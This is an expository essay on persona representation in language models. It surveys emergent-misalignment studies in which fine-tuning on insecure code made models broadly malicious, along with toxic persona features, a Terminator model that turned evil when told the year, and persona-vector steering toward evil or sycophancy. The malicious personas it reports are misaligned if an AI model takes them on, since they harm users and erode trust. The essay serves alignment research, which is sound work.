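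Another language model, GPT-4o, rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fit human values) and separately for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, as we would expect from the calculation above.

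The size of the effect varies between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, ran the experiment on four model families, with secure code as the control. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but was 93.6 after secure code. For Qwen3, an open model, insecure code lowered the score from 93.1 to 61.0, but secure code also lowered it, to 82.1. Some of Qwen3's drop therefore came from the fine-tuning itself, not from what the code implied about its author.

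Even a rate of 50% is well below the near certainty that applying Bayes' rule literally would produce. Several things could explain the gap. A malicious character might hide its malice on most questions. The 6,000 examples resemble one another, so the last few thousand may add little evidence. The list of hypotheses is also too short, since an Assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent would predict the training examples just as well as a malicious one. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

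*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* argues that how far misalignment spreads depends on the fine-tuning method, which is a further difficulty for the strict conditioning view. If fine-tuning were only conditioning, the same examples would provide the same evidence under any method, and misalignment should spread equally far.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI examined the affected models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning and found several features that they associated with misaligned personas. One, which they called the toxic persona feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Marks and colleagues point out that this feature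 also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, which suggests that fine-tuning used a feature the model already had.

The researchers at OpenAI also found the effect in models that had never had safety training, so it can't be only a loss of that training. Further fine-tuning on just a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is what one would expect if the well-behaved Assistant persona had become less probable but was still in the model.

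In another 2025 study, which involved no harmful behaviour, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it claimed that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. A person who uses those bird names is more likely to have lived in the nineteenth century, so on the selection account the training is evidence that the Assistant did too.

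In the same study, researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the original film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. The training had shown it only the good Terminator, so the model must have used what it had learned about the films during pre-training.

### Which reading the experiments favour

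The experiments with insecure code and bird names do not show whether a model stores a list of personas or produces them with shared machinery. A model with a list could give more weight to its entries for malicious programmers or Victorian naturalists. A model with shared machinery could raise its setting for malice or move its setting for the year back by 140 years. In both cases the new persona would bring its other characteristics with it, which is what the researchers observed.

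Other experiments separate competing explanations a little better. Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the inference account, which closely resembles the persona selection model, the language model treats bad training data as evidence about the data's author and revises its representation of that author, which it uses in every domain. In the accumulation account, fine-tuning changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters also happen to affect other behaviour.

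Nadaf looked for the representation in an open model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains, including code and sport. The differences lay along similar directions in all four, overlapping 657 times as much as randomly chosen directions would.

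Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So this model seems to use much the same representation of recklessness for a reckless programmer and a reckless athlete, as one would expect if personas share machinery, rather than storing the two as unrelated entries.

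These results warrant caution. They all come from one fairly small model that had already been through post-training, so they can't show that the shared directions date from pre-training. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Another result is harder for the inference account to explain. Nadaf could not reproduce the finding that presenting insecure code as teaching material reduces misalignment. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the plain version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of the first training step.

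If fine-tuning on insecure code only shifts weight from a good Assistant to a malicious one, the model should still be able to play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente tested this by asking models to play 100 personas and answer a questionnaire about morality ten times as each. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the answers became less nuanced, with GPT-4o choosing one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. A persona's answers to the same question also varied more between attempts. Scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall.

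They conclude that harmful fine-tuning changes the Assistant and also damages the mechanisms for playing personas, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. Fine-tuning changed how the models played a hundred characters who weren't in the training examples, which is easier to explain if the characters all depend on shared parts of the model. But fine-tuning on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%, so a good part of the change didn't come from harmful training data. Personas stored as entries in a list could also be damaged together if their parameters overlapped.

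An experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives the list reading some support. The researchers pre-trained a model on data that included a planted persona, an assistant that cited the articles of a written constitution. They then post-trained the model on data from which they had removed every example citing certain articles. The finished model still cited those articles, whereas a model without the planted persona never did. Post-training had selected the persona by some of its features, and the model also reproduced details that were absent from the post-training data. It must have stored those details during pre-training and linked them to that one persona.

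This persona was not a typical author, though, because the researchers had deliberately written it into the pre-training data. The result shows that a model can store a specific record of a character that its developers teach it. Such records are compatible with shared machinery, and a model may well have both.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) that suggests how small a record of a persona can be. Berglund's team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The model could already write German, so it needed to store only a link between the name and the language.

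### Could the account have explained the opposite?

One commenter on the post objected that the selection account could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment equally well. Writing secure code is hard, and most people who write insecure code are badly trained, not malicious. If the fine-tuned models had remained harmless, supporters of the account could have said that the models had correctly inferred a careless programmer. The commenter wanted surprising predictions instead of explanations after the fact.

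Marks replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary mistakes. He estimated that about a sixth of them inserted an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. In most examples the model had only a few lines to fill in, and those lines always contained a security hole. He also argued that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. The malicious hypothesis only has to become more probable than it was, even if it isn't the most probable one.

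The earlier calculation shows that both of them have a point. Suppose the security holes do look like ordinary slips, so that a careless Assistant and a malicious one would each produce them with a probability of 0.05. The updated probabilities are then about 15% for an ethical Assistant, 76% for a careless one and 8% for a malicious one. Carelessness is by far the best explanation, as the commenter argued, but the probability of malice still rises from 1% to 8% because an ethical Assistant is much less likely to produce these examples.

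Marks admitted that he would not have treated a lack of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the account. He thought the bird names were a clearer case, since nobody could plausibly claim that archaic names point to a modern speaker. The commenter tried to imagine an obscure internet subculture that used them for fun, but conceded this was a stretch. Marks added that he had not sought evidence to fit a theory he already held, because emergent misalignment had helped persuade him of it. The commenter still suspected hindsight, because the opposite result might have persuaded Marks just as well.

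A more recent result shows that the worry is real. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the features behind emergent misalignment to documents in a pre-training collection. They searched a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial instruction-response pairs with the same content did.

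A supporter of the selection account can easily explain why the villain stories did not cause misalignment: a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, whereas a villainous response to an instruction is evidence about the Assistant. Yet Marks and colleagues also cite as support the finding by Tice and colleagues (2026) that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to an AI assistant's pre-training data made its behaviour worse. The two results can be reconciled, since a story about an AI bears more directly on an Assistant that is itself an AI. But if the villain stories had caused misalignment, supporters could have explained that too. The account is most informative where the training data point clearly to one kind of author, as with the birds, and much less informative where several kinds would fit.

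### What post-training adds

If post-training only selected among existing personas, the post-trained model should contain nothing new. Much of what it contains does carry over from the base model. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the model after post-training.

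But Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found some features only in post-trained models. In one study, by Minder and colleagues (2025), these features made up less than 1% of the total. Many of them related to refusing requests, responding to false information, or the markers that separate the user's words from the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues don't know whether such features extend the Assistant persona or are learned from scratch. A small share of features could also have a large effect on behaviour, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much post-training adds.

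Their own experiment with coin flips is harder to explain by selection alone. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give it. If the coin lands heads, the model will work out a probability with dice, which is among the tasks it most prefers, and if it lands tails, the model will write a program to help poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, while the user is still speaking. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

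Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions of the coin toss, pairing five tasks the model prefers with five it avoids and swapping the sides of the coin. The post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the base model gave each side around 50%. Post-training had focused on the Assistant's replies, but it also changed what the model wrote as the user.

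Marks and colleagues consider leakage as one possible explanation, in which the Assistant's traits gain weight in everything the model writes, perhaps for every persona it simulates. Leakage would make sense if the same machinery produced both the user and the Assistant, because training one would then affect the other, whereas separate entries in a list should be easier to change one at a time. But they also suggest that the model may have learned to continue stories in which events tend to turn out as the Assistant prefers. In that case the user's persona might be unchanged, and the coin flips would not be evidence of how the model stores it.

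## The view that models build authors from shared traits

The generalisation account relies on the overlap between authors. Ines Valcourt, the imaginary piano tuner, shares most of her habits with other people in the training data. If a model has learned how age, trade, formality and bad temper each affect a text, and which of them tend to occur together, it can predict much of what she writes without storing a record of her.

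Traits are also far easier to learn than authors. In a training set of 15.1 trillion tokens, a trait that 1% of authors share affects about 150 billion tokens, while an average author contributes perhaps twenty documents. The model can learn the trait from all those tokens without information about who wrote them.

Once a model has learned how each trait affects wording, it can combine the traits. Thirty yes-or-no traits allow more than a billion combinations, so the model could write as a billion different people, including some who never existed. This works only if traits combine in a regular way. The effect of one trait can depend on others, as when an elderly judge's sarcasm differs from a teenager's. If every combination had its own peculiar effect on wording, the model would have to learn the combinations one by one, which would be much like storing a list of authors.

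Training could still favour records if they made predictions much better, and we can estimate how much better.

### What a stored record is worth

Three ideal models could predict the same document using different information. The informed model has an accurate record of every author and the identity of this document's author. The list model has the same records but not the author's identity. The trait model has no records of individual authors, only information about how each trait affects wording and how the traits vary among authors.

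If there are N equally likely authors, the list model averages over them:

p(text) = (1/N) × [p(text | author 1) + … + p(text | author N)]

No term in the brackets is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true author. Therefore p(text) is at least p(text | true author) / N. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about penalties:

list model's penalty ≤ informed model's penalty + log₂ N

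For a billion authors, log₂ N is about 30 bits, which is the most the list model can lose over a whole document of any length. In a 1,000-token document, that is at most 0.03 bits per token, so a model with all the records loses very little by not knowing the author's name.

The trait model has to work out the author's traits as it reads. Take one trait, such as formality, and treat it as a number. After k tokens, the model's estimate is like an average of k noisy measurements, so its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A small error in the estimate adds a penalty on the next token that is proportional to the squared error. In the standard case the constants cancel, leaving an extra cost of about 0.72/k bits. Over n tokens this adds up to

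0.72 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ 0.72 × ln n ≈ ½ log₂ n bits

With d independent traits, the total is (d/2) log₂ n bits. Subtracting the list model's 30 bits gives the approximate value of having a billion records. The table shows this difference for a document of 1,000 tokens.

| Independent traits | Cost of inferring them | Saved by a billion records | Saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 bits | about 0 | about 0 |
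| 10 | 50 bits | 20 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 50 | 250 bits | 220 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 240 | 1,200 bits | 1,170 bits | 1.2 bits |

Suppose authors differ in six traits, and a thousand tokens fix each trait to about one part in √1,000, or 32. That gives 32⁶ distinguishable kinds of author, which is about a billion. With a billion real authors, there is roughly one for every kind, so storing a record of each one adds almost no information beyond the general distribution.

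The formula assumes that the traits are independent, that each affects every stretch of text, and that the document has many more tokens than the author has traits. With 240 traits, the document has only about four tokens per trait, so 1,200 bits is probably much too high. If a general model's penalty is about three bits per token, the total for the document is 3,000 bits, and it is hard to believe that knowing the author's traits would remove two fifths of that.

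Coarser traits lower the figure. With only four levels per trait, averaging over every possible sheet of 240 traits adds at most 480 bits, the size of one sheet. The figure also falls when each token reveals less about a trait. A trait that follows a bell curve adds ½ log₂(1 + sn) bits, where s measures how much one token reveals about the trait compared with how much authors vary in it. The table in effect uses s = 1. With s = 0.01, 240 traits add about 415 bits, and ten traits add 17, less than the 30 bits needed to pick out one author in a billion.

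A record of an author therefore adds less when authors vary in fewer dimensions. Traits that always go together count as one dimension. Lu and colleagues found overlap among their 240 traits, which gives some reason to expect that the number of dimensions is small.

A record also helps only when the text reveals who is writing. A model with a record of Valcourt can use it from the first token if her name is at the top of the page. Without a name, the list model has to identify the author from the text. Singling out one person in a billion takes about 30 bits, but learning ten traits as accurately as a twenty-token anonymous comment allows provides only about 22. And if a record is built from someone's only document, there is no other document for it to help with.

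The argument so far covers only an author's traits. A model can't infer from general patterns that Valcourt lost her tuning fork in Ghent, but storing that fact would reduce its prediction loss by several bits whenever she mentions the town again. Some theories of learning hold that a model must memorise rare cases, such as unusual facts and unusual authors, to predict well.

### Truthfulness as a shared trait

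Real models may not behave like the ideal ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for a trait that a model could apply to authors and subjects it had not seen together. They picked truthfulness because no source in the training data is right about everything. A model that stored each source separately could predict a health agency's claims about vaccines and an encyclopedia's claims about Rome, but nothing in it would connect the two sources as truthful.

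Their hypothesis has two levels. An agent, which is their word for an author, produces text x from its own beliefs and style θ, and a group of similar agents shares a common source λ from which their individual θs come:

θ ~ p(θ | λ), then x ~ p(x | θ)

Joshi and colleagues call λ a persona, but it describes a cluster of authors, so it is closer to what this account calls a trait. They propose that models infer the cluster from the context and write accordingly, and that this is possible only if truthful authors share features, such as a formal style.

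To get evidence from a working language model, the researchers used Alpaca, an early model with post-training. They gave it questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions and trained a simple classifier on its activations from before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct. The classifier did no better than chance when it used activations from the instructions that preceded every question, and it improved as the model read more of the question.

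This result is modest, and it doesn't show that Alpaca had inferred anything about an author. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may instead be detecting the question's style or the false assumption that some questions contain.

Fine-tuning had larger effects. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to the other questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions were factually unrelated, so the model couldn't have got the new answers from the training examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia, as a control, did not raise truthfulness.

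But "no" is often the right answer in this collection, and a model could learn to say "no" more often without becoming more truthful. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%. So there is better evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions than that truthfulness does.

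In the experiment that bears most directly on authors, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations. The equations used invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, the true answer for an operator applied to 3 and 2 might be 5, by addition, and the false answer 1, by subtraction. Each equation began with a token that named its agent, and truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time.

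Agents A, B and C appeared with all four operators. Agents D to G appeared with only three, and the experiment tested how the model predicted they would use the fourth. In one version of the data, A and B were always truthful and C was always untruthful. The model then predicted that G, who had been truthful on three operators, would be truthful on the fourth, and that the untruthful D would be untruthful. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The model then predicted that G would give the false answer, apparently because the agent most like G on the other operators used the false meaning of the fourth.

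The training data never showed G using the fourth operator, so the model's prediction can't have come from a record of this. It relied on the behaviour of similar agents, and whether this gave a sensible prediction depended on whether truthfulness was a consistent trait in the training data. The model may well have stored something about G under G's token, though. There were only seven agents to distinguish, and every equation carried a name, which real documents often lack.

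### From a list of tasks to a general rule

An experiment that varied only the number of authors in the training data could show what a model does when there are too many to store separately. Nobody can run that experiment on web data, but researchers have done something similar with simple mathematical tasks.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and a result y, which is the sum of the numbers in x weighted by w, plus some noise. It has to predict y for the next x. The researchers drew the numbers for M tasks from a bell curve and trained a model on an unlimited supply of new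 examples of those M tasks.

A model could follow either of two ideal strategies. It could keep a list of the M training tasks and average their predictions, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples so far. Or it could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate w using only the examples and the bell curve from which all tasks are drawn. Ridge regression is better on new tasks, but the training objective favours the list because it rewards only performance on the training tasks, where the list is better.

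With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved as if they had the list and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task made a model more like the list. Above it, more examples made the model more like ridge regression, even though the list would have given a lower penalty on its training data.

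Raventós and colleagues found that the models did better on new tasks than a list in which every task was blurred into a cloud, even when the amount of blurring was chosen to work best on new tasks. A blurred list therefore doesn't explain the result. They also tested tasks midway between two training tasks. A model trained on 32 tasks did poorly at the midpoint, while one trained on 32,768 did as well there as ridge regression.

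Lack of room does not seem to be the main reason either. Their standard model has 8 layers and a width of 128, which by the usual formula gives it about 1.6 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it can hold around 3 million bits. A list of 32,768 tasks needs only 1.3 million, if each task is eight numbers stored at five bits each. The model was also trained on each task nearly 4,000 times. Making it wider did not move the threshold, although giving a smaller model more width or depth did raise it. So a model can have room for a list, be trained on every entry thousands of times and still learn the general rule.

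### Why the general rule wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They trained models on regression, on a classification task and on guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn, and modelled their behaviour as a weighted average of a memorising strategy and a generalising one. The weights follow from

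log odds of memorising = γ t^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here t is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorising strategy predicts the training data, and C is how much more complex it is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy requires. The memorising strategy requires the list, so C grows with the number of tasks. They set the constants α and γ, and a third constant inside C, by fitting the formula to the models' predictions. With only those three constants, the formula matched the models very closely across 11 training runs.

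Early in training t is small, so the simpler strategy has the advantage. Later, the list's better predictions can outweigh its complexity. This would explain why models with a moderate number of tasks often generalise first and memorise afterwards. The 2026 paper *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* reports the same sequence at 32 tasks. It sampled thousands of a trained model's continuations to recover the assumptions behind its predictions, and found that these assumptions moved from the list towards the general distribution as the number of tasks grew.

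ΔL is the value of a record, measured for tasks instead of authors. If authors vary in only ten dimensions, a billion records save about 0.02 bits per token, so ΔL is tiny and C is enormous. Wurgaft and colleagues note that when the two strategies make almost the same predictions, the time before a model switches to memorising could approach infinity.

Raventós and colleagues found that when there were very many tasks, further training only made models more general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw such models drift slowly towards memorising. They also found that wider models memorised more, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller in larger models. If the drift and the effect of width both occur in language models, large models that train for a long time should store more about individual authors than small ones do.

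Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) suggest in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that there are two thresholds with different causes. Their tasks were Markov chains, rules that give the probability of each symbol based on the one before it. A model can learn a chain by counting which symbols follow which in the text so far, or it can recognise the chain from training and look up its probabilities. The second method needs less text but requires a stored copy of every chain.

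Their two-layer models memorised when trained on up to about 94 chains. The threshold arose because whichever mechanism formed first, memorising or counting, tended to block the other. Slowing the development of counting roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model each chain's identity raised it tenfold. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, models learned to count and later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues estimate that models would never switch above 7,000 chains, because the part of the network that turns a chain's identity into predictions can't hold more. They extrapolated this from how long the switch took, since no finite training run could confirm it.

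The tenfold effect of supplying identities is suggestive. Without labels, which most web documents also lack, memorising was much less likely.

### How far tasks resemble authors

In the analogy, a task stands for an author, the examples in the prompt for the text so far, and the hidden numbers for the author's traits. A list of tasks then corresponds to records of individual authors, and ridge regression corresponds to inferring traits from the text so far.

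The numbers support the generalisation account. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 dimensions to about 65,000 at 32. Extending that trend to 240 dimensions gives about half a million tasks, some 2,000 times fewer than a billion authors. This is a long extrapolation from very small models, and results from small models often don't hold for large ones. Raventós and colleagues also caution that it isn't clear how to divide a collection of text into tasks.

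Real traits are correlated, while the hidden numbers in the original experiments were independent, but this difference probably matters little. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that models still change from memorising to generalising when the training tasks have a more structured distribution.

The shape of the distribution may matter more. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers on 256 regression tasks and varied their kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's extreme values depart from those of a bell curve. All the models began by generalising. Those whose tasks had the usual kurtosis for a random sample then started to memorise, those with less did so later, and those with none kept generalising throughout training. Authors surely don't follow a bell curve, because they include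 odd clusters and extreme cases, so a language model is more likely to memorise them than if they were smoothly distributed.

A bigger weakness is that most of these experiments show the model every task equally often, while some authors contribute far more text to training data than others. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested tasks that appeared at unequal rates. Three common tasks made up 90% of their training data, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the remaining 10%. In one version, each task was a loaded die, and the model had to predict a series of rolls.

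With enough rare tasks, a single model used both strategies. It identified the three common dice and retrieved what it had learned about them, and it estimated the odds for an unfamiliar die from the rolls so far. The two strategies used nearly separate directions in the model's activations. When Yan and colleagues removed the directions for the common dice, the model lost all its gain from context on those dice but only 12% of its gain on unfamiliar ones. When they removed the other directions, it lost 96% of its gain on unfamiliar dice and 4% on common ones.

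Yan and colleagues explain the transition differently from Gibson and colleagues. Adding rare tasks left less data for each one, so they tested whether the transition came from this shortage of data or from the model's limited capacity. Making the model wider only delayed the transition, but keeping the amount of data per rare task fixed removed it, at least over the range they could test. This suggests that whether a model stores a record of an author depends mostly on how much of their writing it sees, and that it keeps records of famous authors and represents everyone else through shared traits.

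A model's size still affects what it can learn from rare material. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted two artificial tasks at different frequencies into the training data of OLMo, an openly documented language model. Only the larger versions learned the tasks when they were rare. The tasks involved general rules, such as how to compare two items, so the result applies more directly to rare traits than to records of individual authors. For example, a large model might learn a dialect that only a few thousand people write, while a small one would miss it.

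The tasks are also far simpler than authors. A regression task consists of eight numbers and a die of six probabilities, and a few dozen examples reveal most of what there is to know about either. But half a blog post doesn't reveal the year its author was born unless she mentions it. The experiments therefore support the claim that models infer traits, but have little bearing on facts about particular people.

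Yan and colleagues took one step towards real personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters, up to 128 statements that a character might make about itself, then expressed the model's activations as a mixture of three characters' typical activations. The three characters had equal weights of one third before any statements, and the correct character's weight rose to 0.95 after 128. The model evidently updated its estimate of who was speaking, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. But the analysis allowed only mixtures of three characters, and either a stored character or a newly assembled one could produce this pattern.

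### Where the two accounts part

In both the selection and generalisation accounts, a model infers from the text who is writing and adjusts its predictions as it reads more. Changing one trait also shifts others that usually accompany it, so both accounts can explain why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere. If selection means choosing settings for shared mechanisms, the two accounts describe nearly the same model.

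The two accounts differ on whether a persona exists before the model uses it. On the list reading of the selection account, Valcourt's persona is already in the parameters. On the generalisation account, the parameters hold only what the model needs to produce the persona in its activations as it reads her post. The difference is like that between a printed multiplication table, which contains its products, and a calculator, which works them out.

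Describing a model as Bayesian doesn't show that it stores a list, just as the selection account's formula doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, explains that training teaches a transformer to make predictions from context that approximate those Bayes' rule would produce. The transformer does not apply the rule to a written-down prior.

Gibson and colleagues found a mechanism that makes the distinction more concrete. When their models memorised, the models averaged over the text to form a short list of activations that identified the chain. When the researchers swapped in the list from another chain, the model predicted as if it were reading that chain. With K chains in training, the list can carry at most log₂ K bits about which chain the text came from, and training brought it close to that limit. The list worked as a pointer to information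 stored in the parameters. In a simplified version of the network trained on very many chains, the same mechanism generalised instead, provided the list was long enough to describe the chain itself.

A persona in a language model's activations could likewise be a pointer to a stored record of the author or a description of the author. A pointer to one of a billion authors needs only 30 bits, but the record must already be in the parameters. A description takes up more room in the activations but doesn't need a record. The experiments with common and rare dice show that one model can use both.

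In their arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true and false answers from their small model's activations just before it answered. Whichever kind of agent the equation named, the classifiers recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, compared with under 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the agent. The result does not cleanly favor either account, because the selection was between two answers that every agent shared, and a general trait determined which one the model used.

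A better test is to ask for combinations of traits that no author had. A model that only selects from stored personas should do poorly on these and fall back on the nearest stored one, as the regression models trained on 32 tasks did at the midpoint between two tasks. A model that combines traits should handle them about as well as familiar combinations. The Assistant may be such a case, since no human author has combined expert knowledge of nearly every subject with endless patience for strangers' questions. Human characters are a good guide to how the Assistant will behave if post-training stays roughly within the range of existing personas, as Marks and colleagues expect, but a poorer one if it can produce a mixture well outside that range. The regression experiments can't settle which is right, because their new tasks came from the same bell curve as the old ones.

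## Whether personas inside models share their parts

Experiments with regression tasks and dice show what small models can do, but to find out how a language model represents personas, researchers have to examine its activations and parameters. If the model builds personas from shared traits, it should represent many characters along a few common directions, and shifting its activations along one of these directions should change all the characters in a similar way. If it stores each persona separately, some of its parameters should matter for only one persona.

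### Finding the direction for a trait

For every token, each layer of a model produces several thousand activations. We can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait or a role.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method for finding one in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* adapts it to base models. For the trait "evil", the steps are:

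1. Write two contrasting prompts, one that leads the model to act evilly and one that leads it to act harmlessly.
2. Have the model respond to the same situations under both prompts. In one of them, someone finds a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have another language model score each response from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard those that score too low on either.
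4. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining responses, separately for the evil ones and the harmless ones.
5. Subtract the harmless average from the evil average.

Both sets of responses are about the same wallets and neighbours, so what the activations represent about those subjects appears in both averages. Subtracting one average from the other largely cancels this shared content and leaves the difference between evil and harmless responses.

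That difference could still be a side effect. Evil responses might be shorter or cruder, for example, and the vector might mostly track length. Researchers therefore test it by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while it responds to new, neutral prompts:

h ← h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the list of activations, v/‖v‖ is the persona vector scaled to length one, μ is the typical length of h at that layer, and c sets the strength. If the responses become more evil without any instruction in the prompt to be evil, the direction affects behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chen and colleagues found seven persona vectors in two small post-trained models, including ones for sycophancy, apathy and humour. Adding a vector produced its trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

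*Tracing Persona Vectors* extracted vectors for four traits from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at 17 points during pre-training. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, the paper described a character called Alex and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but they could steer the finished, post-trained model. The traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely any effect by the end.

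The same researchers ran a better test of sharing by comparing three kinds of text. They extracted a vector for evil from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from stories, then used each vector to steer the model on all three. Without steering, the average evil score was 1.6 out of 100. The story vector raised the score in dialogues by 25.5 points, more than the dialogue vector did (18.8 points). The dialogue vector raised the score in stories by only 3.7 points, which could be chance. Still, the model's representations of evil in stories and dialogues are evidently related.

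Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. When the model acts as the Assistant, activations along this direction are high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When it acts as an evil character, they are high for the phishing email. Several characters therefore appear to use the same direction, which seems to represent the preferences of whichever one is speaking. Beckmann and Butlin hypothesize that personas share most of their underlying circuitry, because a model with fixed capacity can represent more by reusing it.

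### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues made the broadest attempt to map personas. They had Claude Sonnet 4 help draw up 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and hive, and write five prompts for each. Three post-trained models then answered 240 questions under every prompt, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. For each role, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the answers in which it fully played the role, and separately over those in which it partly did. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

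They used principal component analysis to see how these vectors were arranged. Each role is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and together the roles form a cloud. The first principal component is the line along which the cloud is most spread out. The second is the line of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the points from the centre of the cloud. If 400 roles had nothing in common and differed equally from one another, all the components would have equal shares, and about 280 of them would be needed to reach 70% of the variance.

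The models needed far fewer components. According to Beckmann and Butlin's account of the study, 4 components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The first component was very similar in all three models. It ran from roles such as bard and ghost to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, which were close to the models' default Assistant. Lu and colleagues then defined a similar direction more precisely, as the default Assistant's average activations minus those of the models when role-playing, and called it the Assistant Axis. The other components matched less well. The second ran from collective beings, such as swarms, to individuals in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. Gemma's third component was nearly perpendicular to Qwen's and Llama's. So the personas in one model share directions, but different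 models don't necessarily use the same ones.

The first component of their 240 traits also reflected closeness to the Assistant, running from calm and conscientious to flippant and mercurial.

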